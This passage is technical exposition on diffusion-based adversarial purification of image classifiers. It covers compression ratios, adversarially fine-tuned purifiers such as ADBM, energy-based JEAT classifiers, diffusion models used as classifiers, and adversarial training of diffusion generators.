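### How purification shrinks small changes

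When the attacker knows the noise, the remaining protection comes from compression, meaning that purification moves nearby images closer together. Liu and Wei purified slightly different versions of the same image, which started at an average ℓ2 distance of 1.00 from their centre. This distance shrank to 0.24 when every version was purified with the same random draws, but grew to 3.28 when the draws differed.

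They measure compression with the ratio

$$\mathrm{CR}=\frac{\|f(x+\eta)-f(x)\|}{\|\eta\|}$$

where $f$ is the purifier with its random draws fixed and $\eta$ is a small change. A ratio of 0.23 means that a change is only 23% as large when it reaches the classifier. An attack of eight brightness steps then has roughly the effect of one slightly below two steps, which some images withstand even with an ordinary classifier.

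To predict robust accuracy, Liu and Wei first measured the smallest attack that fooled the classifier on each purified clean image, without passing the attack through the purifier. They then used the average compression ratio to estimate how many images the full defence would protect. For 100 steps, they predicted 26.0% for DDPM (measured: 23.7%), 40.9% for the reverse-only method (measured: 34.9%) and 10.6% for DDIM (measured: 10.9%).

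Across the same fifteen settings, higher robust accuracy has a rank correlation of 0.99 with stronger compression and about 0.6 with lower FID. The reverse-only method compresses the most at every step count, which explains why it is so robust despite its rising FID.

Compression comes from the way a diffusion model pulls unlikely images towards likely ones. Liu and Wei illustrate this with a Gaussian distribution. One step of size $h$ along the gradient of its log-probability multiplies a deviation in a given direction by

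$$1-\frac{h}{\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the data in that direction. For $h=0.01$, a deviation shrinks to 75% of its size if $\sigma=0.2$, but only to 99% if $\sigma=1$. After ten steps, about 6% of the first deviation is left and 90% of the second. A purifier therefore removes changes that real images rarely show and largely preserves changes that resemble normal variation.

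This also suggests why FID is a poor guide to robustness. FID evaluates only the purifier's output images, while compression depends on how the purifier responds to a small change in one input. Two purifiers could produce equally realistic images but pass on very different fractions of an adversarial perturbation.

### Training the purifier on attacked images

DiffPure's diffusion model was never trained on attacked images. Li and colleagues argue that it can therefore remove an attack only when DiffPure adds enough noise to make attacked and clean images look alike, but that this much noise also destroys parts of the picture.

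The adversarial diffusion bridge model (ADBM), an alternative to DiffPure, fine-tunes the diffusion model on pairs of images, teaching it to recover each clean original from a noisy attacked version. ADBM's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was on average 4.4 points higher than DiffPure's, with similar clean accuracy.

Liu and colleagues take a related approach. Their training program alternates between two steps:

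1. With both networks frozen, it searches for a change to the image that makes the classifier fail even after the diffusion model has reconstructed the image.
2. It then updates the diffusion model so that it removes this change.

Diffusion models expect Gaussian noise, so the program also replaces the values of each change with Gaussian ones while keeping their order from smallest to largest. Liu and colleagues report consistent gains in robustness across several diffusion methods, data sets and attacks. Both approaches train the purifier for the task it will perform rather than to lower FID.

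### Classifiers that can also generate images

Some networks both classify and generate images. In these, realistic images and robustness can improve together because the same training produces both.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, explain the connection with energy, a number that is low for images the network treats as likely. If $f(x)[y]$ is a classifier's output for class $y$, they define

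$$E(x,y)=-f(x)[y],\qquad E(x)=-\log\sum_k e^{f(x)[k]}$$

The usual cross-entropy loss is then $E(x,y)-E(x)$. An attack finds a nearby image with high energy for the correct class, and adversarial training lowers that energy. Repeating this creates a broad region of low energy around each real image.

To generate a picture of a ship, the program starts from a rough random image and changes it step by step to lower its energy for the class "ship", adding a little noise each time. With an ordinary classifier, the low-energy images are unlike real photographs, so the result is unrealistic. An adversarially trained classifier gives more recognisable pictures.

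Random noise in training has a similar but weaker effect. Zhu and colleagues trained three classifiers with noise of 8, 16 and 24 brightness steps. The classifiers had almost the same clean accuracy, but only the one trained with the strongest noise produced clearly recognisable objects. The researchers think much larger noise is necessary because random changes seldom point in the direction that raises energy fastest.

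They also developed joint energy adversarial training (JEAT), which attacks $E(x,y)$ directly. At 8/255, attacking this energy alone reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 94.39% to 0.11%, compared with 0.12% for attacking the usual loss. JEAT then trains the network to give high joint probability to images and their labels. JEM, an earlier hybrid, used the same objective without attacks.

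Images generated with JEAT had an Inception Score of 8.80, compared with 7.50 for those from earlier robust classifiers. Zhu and colleagues also report better robustness with JEAT. Because the Inception Score is computed without real images, this result cannot show how FID would relate to robust accuracy. It does suggest that robustness and image quality can have a common cause, in this case adversarial training.

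### Diffusion models as classifiers

A diffusion model can also do the classification itself. Li and colleagues describe a method by Chen, Dong and colleagues that applies Bayes' rule:

$$p(y|x)=\frac{p(x|y)\,p(y)}{\sum_k p(x|k)\,p(k)}$$

The model estimates how likely the image is given each class, and the classifier picks the class with the highest likelihood. Li and colleagues object that this takes thousands of times as much computation as purification.

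FID alone would not be enough to predict the accuracy of a classifier that compares $p(x|y)$ across classes. Suppose a model ignores the class it is given and always generates from the full mix of CIFAR-10 images. Its FID could be very low, but $p(x|y)$ would be the same for every class, so the classifier could only guess. Robustness also depends on the probabilities the model assigns to attacked images, which may be unlike anything it generates.

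### Adversarial training can improve a generator

Conversely, adversarial training can make a diffusion model a better generator. *Improved Diffusion-Based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) starts from a mismatch between training and generation. During training, the model learns to remove noise added to real images. During generation, each step receives the previous step's output, which already contains small errors. The model may handle these slightly unfamiliar images badly, so errors can accumulate.

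They therefore train each step to work for every input distribution within a small KL divergence of the expected one. They prove that this is equivalent to adding a suitable small change to each noisy training image. In practice, the training program searches for damaging changes, much as in training a robust classifier. This form of adversarial training reuses calculations, so it takes no more computation than standard training.

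Wang and colleagues report better results on CIFAR-10, ImageNet at 64×64 pixels, and text-to-image generation at 512×512, and such improvements can lower FID. But the robustness in their title refers to the diffusion model's tolerance of errors in its own intermediate images, and their method does not train a classifier to resist attacks.
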